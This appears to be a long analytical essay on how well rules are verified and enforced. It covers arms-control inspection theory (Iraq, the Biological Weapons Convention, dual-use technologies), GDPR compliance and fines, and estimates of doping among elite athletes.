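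The argument could also explain Iraq's behaviour after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, which Washington took as a sign of guilt. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also protected Saddam Hussein, and some of the sites inspectors wanted to see were his palaces. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots against him. According to Coe and Vaynman, full access would have prevented the 2003 war by showing that Iraq had disarmed. But it is doubtful that access would have prevented the war, since the United States invaded even after inspectors had returned in late 2002, entered palaces and found no active weapons programme.

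The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder case, because states signed it with no inspections and little other way to detect cheating. Such a deal is possible in the model when the weapon is worth little to B. The United States had already decided that germ weapons were of little military use, but it could not see how much the Soviet military wanted them. The model assumes that each side knows how tempted the other is, and here the Americans seem to have guessed wrong. As Coe and Vaynman would predict, the United States refused when negotiators proposed adding inspections to the convention in 2001, on the grounds that inspections could expose its biological defences and its companies' trade secrets.

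### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) later examined why some technologies make this conflict worse than others. It classifies weapons technologies by two characteristics. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspecting a widespread technology reveals much more than the weapon in question.

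They applied this scheme to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with limited or no inspection: warships, aircraft, tanks |
| Military use hard to recognise | Agreements with close inspection: nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

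Nuclear safeguards are their best example of close inspection that reveals few other military secrets. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

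From the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Reagan administration said it could not verify a full ban, and that inspections would reveal too much about other military and civilian uses of space.

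The two theories give different reasons why missile talks succeeded in the 1970s after similar talks had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the rockets themselves had changed. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads. A few years later, the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. Both changes made cheating easier to see, but they happened too close together to tell how much each contributed to the talks' success.

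The biological treaty is the only agreement in the dead zone, and its failure to stop the Soviet programme supports the theory. The chemical treaty fits the theory less well, because nearly every country has accepted chemical inspections even though chlorine and many other chemicals have far more civilian uses than enriched uranium does. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the narrow military role of chemical weapons and to the limits on inspections that chemical companies won to protect their secrets. But they also describe biological weapons as having a narrow military role, and they still put modern biotechnology in the dead zone. So the theory explains the difference between the two treaties only if readers accept a rather fine distinction about how widely armed forces use each technology.

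Vaynman and Volpe's data also leave out components that are not weapons in themselves, such as microprocessors, so the study does not directly test controls on chips. They expect military AI systems to fall in the dead zone, because an inspector would need to see a system's inner workings to know what it was for.

### Cheating that others could see

Both theories are mainly about whether states can agree on a treaty that would reveal cheating, and less about what happens when other states detect cheating but do too little to stop it. The IAEA caught North Korea cheating in 1993, thirteen years before its first nuclear test. The United States spent five years publicly accusing Russia of breaking the INF Treaty before withdrawing from it. In both cases, nothing the other states were willing to offer or threaten seems to have outweighed the weapon's value to the violator.

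For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with a weapon instead of whether they own it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Use is easier to observe than a hidden stockpile, but Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states can then respond only after the damage is done. In Syria, the response was also weak and slow. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base within days of the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, but another chemical attack followed a year later. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

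## How widely is European data protection law obeyed and enforced?

Researchers have checked tens of thousands of websites for breaches of European data protection law that anyone with a web browser can see, and they have found probable breaches on most of them. The authorities have punished few of these breaches, and companies have so far paid very little of the largest fines.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 25 May 2018. It covers any organisation, wherever it is based, that targets people in the EU and handles data that can identify them. Such data includes many cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser and advertisers use to follow people from site to site. An organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent. It must collect no more than it needs and give people a copy of their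 data on request, normally within a month. The maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, or €20 million if that is higher. Each country has its own data protection authority. In a cross-border case, the authority of the country where the company has its European headquarters takes the lead, though other authorities can object. Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads many of the biggest cases.

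### What websites do with a refusal

Websites that rely on advertising lose money when visitors refuse tracking. Advertisers pay about half as much to reach a visitor without a cookie identifier, according to research that Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) cite in *Privacy & market concentration*. The design of the consent banner affects how many visitors refuse. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, showed different banners to 40 volunteers in the United States as they browsed normally. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A site that makes refusal easy can therefore expect to earn less than a competitor that hides the option.

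In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British sites that used one of five common consent tools, and found that most made refusal hard. They tested whether visitors had to take a clear action to consent, whether rejecting everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and whether all optional boxes started unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites passed all three tests. The true compliance rate among these sites may have been lower, since the law has other requirements that software cannot easily check. The sample left out sites that had built their own banners or had none.

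*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) covered all kinds of cookie banner. The researchers' software visited 85,443 sites popular with European users, clicked the available buttons and recorded which cookies each site then set. It found at least one probable violation on 72.2% of the sites. Of the banners with an "accept" button, 56.7% had no matching way to reject. Of the sites with a reject button, 65.4% still set advertising or analytics cookies after the software clicked it.

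These figures imply that about 5,600 of the 48,843 sites with a cookie notice (11.5%) offered a reject button and appeared to respect it. This is not quite a compliance rate, because a site that does no tracking doesn't need the button, but it shows how far a count of buttons can overstate compliance. The overstatement was greatest for the most popular sites. Those in the top thousand in each country were more likely than obscure sites to have a reject button, but also more likely to ignore it (70% compared with 57%).

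Bouhoula and colleagues also measured their software's detection rate, which few studies of hidden cheating can do. They inspected 500 sites by hand and found 78 that ignored a refusal. The software had caught 49 of these (63%), missed 29, and wrongly flagged five other sites. When checking for sites that tracked visitors without showing any notice, it wrongly flagged 24 and missed five.

Cookie banners have become more likely to offer a reject option. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites where they could detect a banner throughout September 2018 to September 2024, the share with a reject option rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. The trend is more reliable than the level, because the method detected only about half of the banners a person could find, and the archive had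 copied the sites using computers in the United States. The study also checked only that a reject option existed, and the crawl by Bouhoula and colleagues suggests that many of these options do little.

### What happens inside companies

A web crawler cannot detect how a company stores its customers' data or who it shares the data with. Much of the evidence on this comes from noyb, a Vienna-based group led for years by the lawyer Max Schrems. The group campaigns for stricter enforcement and has brought hundreds of complaints against companies, so it has an interest in showing that the law is widely broken.

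In noyb's *DPO survey*, 74% of in-house data protection professionals said that an authority inspecting an average company would find "relevant violations". These professionals know their own companies well, but they were asked about a typical one, so the result does not mean that 74% of companies break the law. The choice of respondents may also have affected the result. noyb recruited 510 data protection officers for a later survey, in July 2025, through its social media accounts and newsletter, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. People who follow a privacy campaign are probably quicker than their colleagues to see a violation. noyb (2026) argues that data protection officers are still the best judges because their legal role is to work on compliance from within.

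The *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) from noyb covers 121 access requests, in which people ask a company for a copy of their data. The requests were connected with noyb's own cases since 2018, and no more than two were counted per company. Only 16.5% received a satisfactory answer, while 53.7% received an incomplete one and almost 30% received none.

The noyb rate is weak evidence of how companies in general behave, because a person who receives a full answer has less reason to go to noyb, and many of the requests went to large technology companies that the group had chosen to challenge. When national authorities examined the right of access in 2024, they covered a much wider group of 1,185 organisations of different sizes and from different sectors, according to Sidley's *EDPB Adopts Report on GDPR Right of Access Following 2024 Coordinated* (2025), a law firm's summary. The noyb figure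 is better evidence that companies with automated tools for answering requests still failed to answer properly when a specialist legal group was pressing them.

### How often a case ends in a fine

Between 2018 and 2023, an average of 1.3% of the cases before data protection authorities ended in a fine. The group noyb calculated this figure in *Data Protection Day* (2025) from statistics published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the national authorities meet. The cases include both complaints and investigations the authorities opened themselves. The rate ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia.

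A 1.3% chance of a fine seems far too low to deter anyone. Even if every breach led to a case and every fine reached the maximum of 4% of yearly revenue, a company would pay on average only 0.05% of its yearly revenue. But the chance varies between companies. A company like Meta, which several groups and authorities watch closely, is much more likely to be fined than a local shop.

If the share of cases ending in a fine were a good measure of enforcement, one might expect better compliance in countries where that share is higher. The table shows noyb's rates alongside Dimova and colleagues' figures for cookie banners. It covers the countries noyb names at the top and bottom of its ranking, except Cyprus, where the sample of websites was too small.

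| Country | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 43% | 0 |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | 14% | 0 |
| Greece | 2.65% | 21% | 4 |
| Croatia | 2.54% | 28% | 5 |
| Ireland | 0.26% | 40% | 4 |
| Sweden | 0.25% | 27% | 9 |
| Finland | 0.21% | 44% | 5 |
| Poland | 0.18% | 20% | 2 |
| France | 0.10% | 42% | 43 |
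| Netherlands | 0.03% | 26% | 14 |

The four countries with the highest fine rates average 26% compliance on cookie banners, and the six with the lowest average 33%. This suggests that the fine rate is a poor guide to how seriously companies take an authority, though it does not show that fines are useless, because cookie banners are only one part of the law. France has one of the lowest fine rates, yet its authority imposed €645 million in cookie fines, more than any other in the study.

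The fine rate has other faults. Some complaints are mistaken, and others end when the company hands over or deletes the data, which may be all the complainant wanted. An authority that makes it easy to complain will receive more weak complaints and so have a lower rate. The rate also excludes orders to stop using data, even though such an order may cost a company more than a fine.

The group compares Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022, from 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that Spanish drivers received that year. The comparison shows how easily a state can punish a violation that a camera can prove. It is not a fair test of how authorities treat complaints, because a complaint begins as an accusation, whereas a speeding ticket normally begins with proof of an offence.

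Evidence of delay is harder to dismiss. *5 Years of the GDPR* (noyb, 2023) reported that 85.9% of the group's 800 or so cases were still undecided, and that more than 58% had been waiting for over 18 months. These cases are probably more complicated than most and often involve companies with good lawyers, but they come from experienced complainants, so poor drafting is unlikely to explain the wait. PPC Land, citing an EDPB evaluation, reports that average times for handling complaints ranged from two to 18 months depending on the authority.

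### The authorities' defence

Data protection authorities say they lack the staff and money to do more. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 of their staff, from all 27 member states, for *GDPR in practice* (2024), which concluded that the gaps in money and staff had not closed enough over the previous 10 to 15 years. Newer authorities and those in small countries were generally worse off. FRA did not check its interviewees' statements, and officials have an obvious reason to ask for larger budgets. But the law gives authorities little control over how many complaints arrive, and interviewees said dealing with them left less time for other work. Some authorities also want stronger investigative powers, including the power to investigate undercover and to fine organisations that refuse to cooperate, according to FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*.

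Ireland's workload gives this defence some support. Its data protection authority received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary, *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Although the authority closed more cases than in 2024, its backlog grew by more than 4,400.

Schrems blames a lack of will. Some authorities' budgets grew by as much as 130% between 2020 and 2024, and noyb points out that the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% without a significant increase in fines. The group also compares that authority's 2023 budget of nearly €37 million with the €1.98 million it imposed in fines that year. This comparison is weak, because an authority that deterred every violation would collect no fines. The Dutch trend is more useful because it suggests that money alone does not produce more fines, though some of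 the new money may have gone to new duties.

### Ireland's uncollected fines

Ireland has imposed by far the largest fines, totalling €4.04 billion by April 2026, according to its Data Protection Commission. The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) reports that companies had paid less than €20 million of this, or about 0.5%, by February.

The main reason these fines are unpaid is that, under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it. A company has 28 days to appeal, and appeals can go through both Irish and European courts. The commission cannot collect the money during an appeal, and it says most of the unpaid cases are under appeal, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

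An unpaid fine can still deter a company that expects to lose its appeal. If money earns 5% a year and the fine carries no interest, paying after five years reduces the fine's present value by only about 22%. Delay weakens deterrence more if the company keeps profiting from the disputed practice until it pays, because its gain grows each year while the fine stays the same.

Critics also accuse the Irish authority of reluctance to act against the companies it supervises. According to noyb, the €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023 came more than ten years after the case began, and Schrems had to go to court against the Irish authority three times to keep it moving. The group's two biggest cases against Meta led to almost €1.6 billion in fines, but only after they had gone to the EDPB. noyb is a party to these disputes and so not neutral, but its EU-wide figures show how much enforcement has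 depended on outside pressure. Its litigation accounts for €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that authorities imposed from 2018 to 2023.

The lead-authority rule lets a multinational company put its European headquarters in the country with the most lenient authority. Companies seem to care which authority they face. When a YouTube user complained about an incomplete answer to an access request, Google argued, unsuccessfully, that the case belonged in Ireland. The case took more than five years, and noyb says Google's argument greatly prolonged it.

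Moving to Ireland has not fully protected companies, however. Other authorities can force a dispute to the EDPB, as they did over Meta. The lead-authority rule also does not apply to the ePrivacy Directive, an older law that covers cookies. In January 2022, France used that law to fine Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million over their consent banners.

### How websites reacted to the deadline and to fines

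Many websites reduced their tracking when the GDPR took effect, before any authority had fined them. Johnson and colleagues scanned more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times between May and December 2018. They counted the outside vendors, such as advertising networks and audience-measurement services, that each site connected to a visitor's browser. These vendors often receive personal data through the connections, so using fewer vendors is one way to comply.

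The average number of vendors per site fell by about 15% around the GDPR's May 2018 deadline, from 14.5 just before it to 12.4 a week after. Three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline. By the end of 2018 the average had returned to its earlier level. Sites' use of advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, fell by 24% at first and was still 6.3% below its starting level in December.

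Sites seem to have feared the new law at first, then worried less when nothing happened. Regulators did not fine anyone over these practices until the end of 2020, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that the lack of enforcement may have contributed to the rebound. But they had no unaffected group of sites for comparison, and vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR. Continued growth at that rate would explain about a fifth of the rebound. Only a third of the broken connections had returned by the end of the year, so most of the increase came from sites taking on vendors they had not used before. The return to the old average therefore partly reflected a changing market.

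There is only weak evidence that sites facing stricter authorities made the largest initial cuts, as they should have if fear of punishment drove those cuts. Johnson and colleagues ranked authorities using a 2008 survey in which 4,835 organisations said how strict their national regulator was. Sites under stricter authorities added fewer vendors back later, but they had also removed slightly fewer at the start. After controlling for other differences between sites, such as popularity and advertising, the study found no statistically clear link between strictness on its own and either change. A ten-year-old survey may also have been a poor guide to what websites expected in 2018.

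The size of the possible fine seems to have mattered more. Sites with only a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. Both risked fines of 4% of worldwide revenue, but the first group earned little of that revenue in Europe and so had less to gain from tracking Europeans. An earlier draft, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), said in its abstract that sites facing greater penalties dropped more vendors. The 2022 version omits this from the abstract and presents the link with fines as a conjecture. Sites with few European visitors may instead have found it easier to switch off tracking for them than to work out what the law required.

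The cuts also helped the largest vendors. When a site used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's and then dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Market concentration among vendors rose by 17% in the first week, though this increase had also disappeared by the end of the year.

The French fines of January 2022 offer a better test of enforcement. Dimova and colleagues found 16% more French sites with a reject option in March 2022, and another 22% by September. The second increase followed Google's announcement in April that it would redesign its own banner. No similar jump followed the 2020 recommendation on cookies from the French authority, CNIL, or the end of its grace period in March 2021. One of the study's authors works at CNIL, but the method is open and the timing is consistent with the fines having an effect. Reject buttons also spread across Europe that year,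 so the fines do not explain the whole increase. In September 2024, most French banners in the sample still had no reject option.

Johnson and colleagues found that websites used fewer vendors around the time of CNIL's 2021 deadline, although Dimova and colleagues saw no jump in reject buttons. Earlier warnings may therefore have had effects that don't show up in a count of reject buttons.

Comparisons between countries are less clear. Across 23 countries, Dimova and colleagues found that how common reject buttons were correlated moderately with the number of cookie cases (0.42) and more strongly with whether the authority had published guidance (0.62). But Denmark, Austria and Germany all ranked in the top four on average over the period with no recorded cookie fines, and reject buttons reached 43% in Slovakia, which had neither cases nor guidance. Dimova and colleagues suggest that enforcement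 elsewhere may have influenced such countries, and that attitudes to privacy probably matter too.

Authorities have mostly pursued websites one at a time, although a few companies supply many of the consent banners. OneTrust, Cookiebot and Google had about 62% of the market for consent tools in 2024. That year, 55% of Cookiebot's banners and 49% of OneTrust's had a reject option, compared with 27% of banners that sites built themselves. Websites can change a supplier's settings, and Dimova and colleagues found that website owners had driven most of the improvement. Rules that stopped suppliers from offering unlawful designs could still affect thousands of sites at once.

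### Faster procedures and looser duties

To speed up cross-border cases, the EU adopted a regulation in November 2025 that will normally give the lead authority 15 months to investigate and propose a decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. It also sets common rules for handling complaints. The regulation does not apply until April 2027, and it does not change court appeals, which are holding up most of Ireland's fines.

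The European Commission has also proposed to loosen the GDPR, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission believes people are abusing the right of access, so one change would limit that right to "data protection purposes". An employer could then refuse a worker's request for a record of hours worked if the worker wanted it for a pay dispute. In April 2026 the proposal was still before the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

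In reply, noyb points to the 83.5% failure rate it reported, but some people could be abusing the right even if many companies ignore it. The group's survey of data protection officers addresses the Commission's argument more directly. More than 70% said that people's rights under the GDPR, and access requests in particular, did not create a significant workload. Officers who follow noyb may be sympathetic to it, but the result still weakens the Commission's argument because they work for the companies that the change is supposed to help.

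Another part of the package, Article 88b, would let people set their tracking preferences once in their browser, which would send them to every site. Dimova and colleagues favour this because websites would no longer design the choice and compliance would be easier to check. However, it would not make websites obey the signal. In the crawl by Bouhoula and colleagues, most sites with a reject button appeared to keep tracking after the software clicked it.

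## How many elite athletes dope despite testing?

Drug-testing laboratories report a banned substance or an unusual result in only 1% to 2% of athletes' samples, but surveys and blood studies suggest that doping is much more common. At the 2011 World Championships in Athletics, two survey methods used on the same athletes gave estimates of 21% and 44% for the share who had knowingly doped in the past year.

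Elite athletes live with checks that few companies would accept. Officials can arrive at an athlete's home without warning and take urine or blood. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement fund in roughly equal shares, writes the common rules and the list of banned substances. National agencies and sports federations do most of the testing. The share of positive tests is a poor guide to how many athletes dope because laboratories put avoiding false accusations ahead of catching every cheat, as Sottas, Robinson and colleagues (2011) explain in *Prevalence of Blood Doping in Samples*.

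### A survey that protects the people who answer it

In a randomised response survey, chance decides which of two questions a person answers, and only that person knows which. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues used this method to survey 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Daegu, South Korea, and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar (*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, 2018).

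Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, the athlete was asked whether it was in the first half of the year. If it fell later in the month, the question was whether the athlete had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only the "yes" or "no", so they couldn't tell whether an athlete who answered "yes" was admitting to doping.

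Suppose that 1,200 athletes take part and 460 say yes. About a third of them, 400, will have had the birthday question, and about half of those, 200, will have said yes to it. The other 260 yeses must come from the 800 athletes who had the doping question, so the estimated doping rate is 260 ÷ 800, or 32.5%. In general, if y is the share of all athletes who say yes and d is the share who dope,

y = 1/6 + (2/3)d, so d = 1.5 × (y − 1/6).

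An estimated 43.6% of athletes in Daegu (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 47.9%) and 57.1% in Doha (52.4% to 61.8%) had doped. Only 0.5% of drug tests in Daegu and 3.6% in Doha were positive, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues, 2026).

The method relies on athletes following the instructions and telling the truth. Dopers who answer "no" make the estimate too low. Confused athletes who answer at random can make it too high, but confusion would have to be extreme to explain these results on its own. By the formula, about 46% of the Daegu athletes must have said yes. If the true doping rate were 20%, only 30% would have said yes, and nearly four in five athletes would have had to answer at random to raise that to 46%. In Doha about 55% said yes, and random answers would have lowered that figure towards 50%.

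Unknown birthdays can also inflate the estimate. In *Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer*, Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) note that in some countries many people do not know their date of birth, and officials record it as 1 January. That date directs athletes to the birthday question, where the answer is "yes". For a true rate of 20% to look like 43.6%, more than a fifth of the Daegu athletes would have had to pick such a person. After testing many kinds of error, the researchers concluded that the true rates were at least 30% and 45%. But the yes-or-no format has no built-in check for false answers. Sayed and colleagues say that no explanation based on athletes ignoring the instructions fully accounts for such high figures.

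### The dispute over the 2011 figures

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) gave much lower estimates for the same events, although Andrea Petróczi had also co-written the 2018 paper. It put past-year doping at 21.2% in Daegu (interval 10% to 33%) and 10.6% in Doha (2% to 19%). These estimates came from a separate set of answers that the researchers had collected at the same time as the original survey, though some later work calls them a re-analysis of that survey.

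In this second format, athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so a group with no dopers should have averaged two, and any doping would have raised the average. In Daegu the average was 1.8, which would imply a negative doping rate. Many athletes must therefore have reported too low a number, and the doping estimate depends on why they did.

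Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes, about 32% in Daegu, ignored the instructions and picked a low number at random. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that athletes had to keep the count in their heads and may have lost track. If each true statement had only a 73% to 80% chance of being counted, the same answers imply that at least 37% of athletes doped in Daegu and 40% in Doha. The assumption that some athletes picked a low number fits the Daegu answers better, while the assumption that they lost count fits the Doha answers better, so the data do not show which is right.

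Answers to a control question about food supplements give a reason to distrust the low doping estimate for Doha. Petróczi and colleagues' method indicated that only 8.6% of athletes there had taken vitamins, minerals or herbal products in the past year. The yes-or-no survey gave 70%, which matches other research on elite athletes. Athletes in Daegu were not asked this control question, so the doping estimate of 21.2% there is harder to dismiss.

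Petróczi and colleagues describe contrary evidence from a study by James and others, in which the same people answered both formats. The two formats gave similar results for a type of supplement (63% and 59%), but for doping the counting format gave 13% and the yes-or-no format gave 55%. So the counting format does not always lose honest answers, and something about a doping question may push the yes-or-no figure up. Petróczi and colleagues add that most indirect surveys of elite athletes give rates between 0 and 25%. Ulrich and colleagues reply that those surveys mainly covered regional or national events, where less was at stake.

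*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024) reports a lower figure again, from an anonymous survey in spring 2020 that asked athletes directly about doping. Of 1,398 athletes, 6.5% to 9.2% reported using something banned in the past year, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. The most common admission, at 4.2%, was using cannabis around competitions. Only 2.9% reported using a type of substance or method that athletes normally use to dope. More than half of the athletes competed in low-risk sports, such as badminton and golf, so the result is weak evidence about track and field.

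Some athletes who dope also deny it when asked directly, even in anonymous surveys. In a German study that Petróczi and colleagues cite, 0.2% of elite athletes admitted doping when asked directly, while an indirect survey estimated 6.8%. The American figure is therefore probably a minimum. Even so, it is several times the share of tested athletes whom the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) punished in 2021, which was about 1% (32 of 3,229).

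### Estimates from blood samples

Blood tests can show how common doping is in a group without proving who doped. Blood doping helps endurance athletes most because it increases the number of red blood cells, which carry oxygen. Sottas and colleagues give the example of 200 white male endurance athletes living at low altitude. If none of them doped, about four should have more than 164 grams of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, per litre of blood. If 30 of them do, about 26 readings, or 13% of the total, need another explanation, and illness can account for only a few of those.

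Sottas and colleagues applied a more elaborate version, which combines seven blood measurements, to 7,289 samples taken from 2,737 leading track and field athletes between 2001 and 2009. They estimated that 14% of the samples showed blood doping. The figure was 18% for endurance athletes and 3% for others, and it ranged from 1% to 48% across groups defined by sex and country. These are shares of samples, not athletes, and officials had retested athletes with abnormal results more often, which pushes the figure up.

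In *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem by using blood from every competitor at the 2011 and 2013 World Championships. They estimated that 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping in 2011. Endurance athletes made up about a third of the field, so that is roughly 6% of all competitors that year. If the 43.6% survey estimate is right, most of the dopers at the 2011 championships must have used other drugs or stopped months earlier. That is possible, since sprinters and throwers have more to gain from steroids than from extra red blood cells, but the gap between the two estimates is large.

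| Estimate | What it counts | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug tests, 2011 | Positive tests in Daegu and Doha | 0.5% and 3.6% | Too low, because tests miss many dopers |
| Ulrich, Pope and colleagues | Any knowing doping in the past year, by yes-or-no survey | 43.6% and 57.1% | Too low if dopers lied, too high if athletes misread the questions |
| Petróczi and colleagues | The same, by counting true statements | 21.2% and 10.6% | Too low if athletes lost count |
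| Ulrich and colleagues | The same counts under another assumption | At least 36.7% and 39.9% | Too high if athletes chose low numbers on purpose |
| Faiss and colleagues | Recent blood doping by endurance athletes in Daegu | 18% | Misses other drugs, and depends on a model of undoped blood |
| Davoren and colleagues | Any doping by US athletes in the past year, by direct question | 6.5% to 9.2% | Too low if dopers denied it |

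These numbers cover different athletes, drugs and periods, so it makes no sense to average them. The most precise estimate the evidence supports is that between about a fifth and a little under half of the athletes at the 2011 World Championships had knowingly doped. Even the low end is about 40 times the rate of positive tests there. Nobody has published a comparable survey of a recent championship, so these figures cannot show how common doping is now.

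### Did the Biological Passport deter doping?

The Athlete Biological Passport, which cycling introduced in 2009 and athletics adopted in 2011, compares athletes with their own past results. Suppose a male runner's haemoglobin has stayed near 135 grams per litre for years and then rises to 155. That level is normal for male endurance athletes but unusual for him. Software uses each new sample to adjust the athlete's personal limits. If a result falls outside them, experts decide whether doping is the likely cause or whether illness or altitude training could explain it. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP) Explained* says that nobody can simply "fail" the passport. Officials also use the passport to choose whom to test for particular drugs.

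The Athlete Biological Passport has produced more than 180 doping violations, according to *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport*. This proves that it catches some athletes, but not that it deters others. Faiss and colleagues expected blood doping to fall after athletics adopted the passport. Their estimate of its prevalence among endurance athletes went from 18% in 2011 to 15% in 2013, a difference that chance could easily explain. The estimate fell from 74% to 9% in one country and from 89% to 25% in another, but rose from zero to 27% in a third. Each of these national estimates is based on fewer than 35 athletes. The Moscow laboratory, whose director later admitted helping Russian athletes to cheat, analysed the 2013 samples. Faiss and colleagues corrected for a general shift in the Moscow readings, but no statistical correction can rule out tampering with individual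 results.

Race times suggest a larger effect in Russia. *Association Between Implementation of the Athlete Biological Passport and Female Elite Runners' Performance* (Iljukov, Kauppi and colleagues, 2020) compared the eight best women at each Russian championship in 2008–2012 with those in 2013–2017. Times became 2.0% to 3.4% slower in four of five events, which is about as much as blood doping can improve them. The number of runners who met international qualifying standards fell from 75 to 50, even though the standards became easier from 2015.

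But authorities eventually punished 40 of the 75 earlier qualifiers, 29 of them on passport evidence. Some of the slowdown therefore came from removing dopers rather than deterring athletes from starting. Russia's suspension from international athletics in late 2015 also gave its runners less to train for, and the study had no other country for comparison.

Worldwide results are mixed. In *The effect of doping, anti-doping measures, and sociological factors*, Dragcevic, Jaksic and colleagues (2025) counted how many of the best times ever run at three distances came from each year between 1968 and 2023. The blood passport was associated with fewer top times only in the women's 800 metres, not in the 5,000 metres, where extra oxygen should help more. Their model also links the years before a test existed for EPO, an endurance drug, to 46 times as many top performances in the women's 100 metres.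 That is hard to believe for a sprint and suggests the model is partly picking up other changes over time.

Evidence from cycling suggests that doping brings smaller gains than it used to. In 2015, an independent commission reported to the sport's governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI). Its witnesses said doping improved performance by perhaps 3% to 5%, compared with 10% to 15% a decade earlier, according to Canadian Cycling Magazine. These figures were opinions, not measurements. The commission also concluded that a clean rider could at least be competitive, Channel 4 reported. If so, the passport and other reforms had weakened the incentive to dope, because riders lost less by staying clean while others cheated.

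The evidence that extreme doping has declined is stronger than the evidence that the number of dopers has fallen much. Reducing extreme doping is an achievement, especially for athletes' health, but it does not make the contest fair, because a 3% advantage in a 27-minute race is still worth almost 50 seconds.

### Russia: when the enforcer cheats

The Moscow laboratory reported positive samples as clean, so more frequent tests could not have exposed the Russian doping scheme. Two insiders did much to expose it. Vitaly Stepanov had worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, and his wife, Yuliya Stepanova, was an 800-metre runner who had doped. They began giving WADA information in 2010, and she secretly recorded coaches and other athletes. Little happened until they went to the German broadcaster ARD, which showed a documentary in December 2014.

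WADA then set up a commission, which reported in November 2015 that doping was deeply rooted in Russian athletics. Grigory Rodchenkov, the director of the Moscow laboratory, left for the United States and told the New York Times in 2016 that he had helped to cover up doping at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA asked to investigate, found that the sports ministry had directed the scheme with help from the security service. He concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had been involved or had benefited between 2011 and 2015. The Russian government has denied running a state programme.

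The international athletics federation suspended Russia in November 2015, and the International Olympic Committee barred the Russian team from the 2018 Winter Games, but 168 Russians competed as neutrals. The Court of Arbitration for Sport also cleared 28 athletes whom the committee had punished for doping at the 2014 Sochi Games, because it found too little evidence against each of them.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) reinstated Russia's anti-doping agency in 2018 on condition that Russia hand over the Moscow laboratory's data. When the data arrived in 2019, WADA's experts found that someone had altered and deleted records. WADA banned Russia's flag and anthem from major events for four years, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut to two. Russians won 71 medals at the Tokyo Olympics in 2021 under the initials of their Olympic committee. The ban was a mild penalty for a state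 that wanted medals, although it embarrassed the government and kept some innocent athletes from competing.

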